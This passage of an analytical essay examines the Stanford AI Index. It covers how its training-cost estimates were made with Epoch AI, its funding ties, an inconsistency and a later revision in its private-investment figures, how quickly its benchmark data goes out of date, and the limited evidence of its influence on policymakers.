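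### Epoch AI and the cost of training

Much of the Index consists of other people's measurements, so its independence also depends on who funded those measurements. For example, the Index team produced the training cost estimates in the 2024 edition jointly with Epoch AI. That edition lists Robi Rahman, a data scientist, both as a researcher affiliated with the Index and as one of Epoch's two data contributors.

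Companies rarely publish what they spend on training a model, so Epoch's researchers searched papers, press releases and technical reports for the type and number of chips, how long the training lasted and how fully the chips were used. They then priced that computing time at the rate for renting similar chips from a cloud provider. For example, a hypothetical training run using 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, at $2 per chip per hour would cost 10,000 × 2,400 × $2 = $48 million. Where a company has not disclosed the training time, researchers can estimate it from the total number of calculations and the speed of the chips, which adds uncertainty.

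On this basis, Stanford HAI put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. These figures are best read as what an outsider would have paid for the same computing. Google makes its own chips and may have spent much less. Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of failed experiments. Halving the assumed rental price would halve the estimate. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than either dollar figure, though it also depends on how well the assumed prices fit each company's chips.

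Open Philanthropy had recommended $8.9 million for Epoch's general support before the 2024 edition came out. General support can pay for any of a group's work, so it isn't known how much went into Epoch's estimates for the Index. But Open Philanthropy probably did more for the Index's data through Epoch than through the $78,000 grant. Its earlier grant to EFF had probably helped with the first edition in a similar way. Epoch was still supplying data to the Index in 2026.

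### Checking one figure

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) gives two different totals for private investment in AI in 2021. The co-directors' opening letter gives $96.5 billion, up 103 per cent from $46 billion in 2020, but the list of main findings on the next page gives $93.5 billion.

The percentage matches $93.5 billion, not $96.5 billion. A rise from $46 billion to $93.5 billion is 103 per cent (93.5 / 46 = 2.03), while a rise to $96.5 billion would be 110 per cent (96.5 / 46 = 2.10). The $93.5 billion figure also appears in the edition's economics chapter, Stanford HAI's *The Economy and Education* (2022), and in the online summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index Report* (2022). The $96.5 billion was almost certainly a slip in the letter. The 2024 edition has a similar slip, describing a rise in the number of incidents as 32.3 "percentage points" when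 the team must have meant per cent.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives private investment in 2022 as $91.9 billion, a fall of 26.7 per cent from 2021. That implies a 2021 figure of 91.9 / (1 − 0.267), or about $125 billion, which is a third more than the $93.5 billion published a year earlier. Late reports of deals or a change in method could explain the revision. A reader who took one number from each edition would calculate a fall of less than 2 per cent and miss what the team presented as the first decline in a decade. To follow a trend, it is safer to take the whole series from a single edition.

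### A yearly report on a fast-moving field

Some of the data is old by the time it appears. The 2024 edition's count of AI publications ended in 2022 because complete figures take so long to assemble. A delay of a year or two matters little for data on laws, degrees or public opinion.

The report's benchmark results go out of date especially quickly. In a summary of the 2026 edition, United Nations University notes that models now reach the top of some tests within months, though those tests were meant to stay hard for years. Stanford HAI reports in the same edition that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of the human baseline in a single year.

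By the end of that year, an official still relying on the figure from its start would have badly underestimated how well AI could write code. The Index can record such a change afterwards and compare it with earlier ones, but it cannot provide timely warning.

### Use by governments

Stanford HAI says that policymakers use the Index "to inform their understanding and decisions about AI", and it prepared a separate summary of the 2025 edition for them. On its current *AI Index* page, it adds that senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to past editions. The page gives no example of a decision they made differently as a result.

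*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the NSF on the computing and data that American researchers need, cites the 2024 edition of the AI Index. The citation shows that people advising a government agency knew of the Index, but it doesn't show whether they used it to support a recommendation or only a passing remark. The NSF was also a supporting partner of the Index that year, so the citation is not entirely independent.

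Proving influence would require more specific evidence, such as a budget request that relied on one of the Index's figures or a legislator who credited it with changing a bill. The report by Ash Carter and others on Soviet nuclear weapons had that kind of effect. Nobody appears to have published a comparable account of the AI Index's influence.
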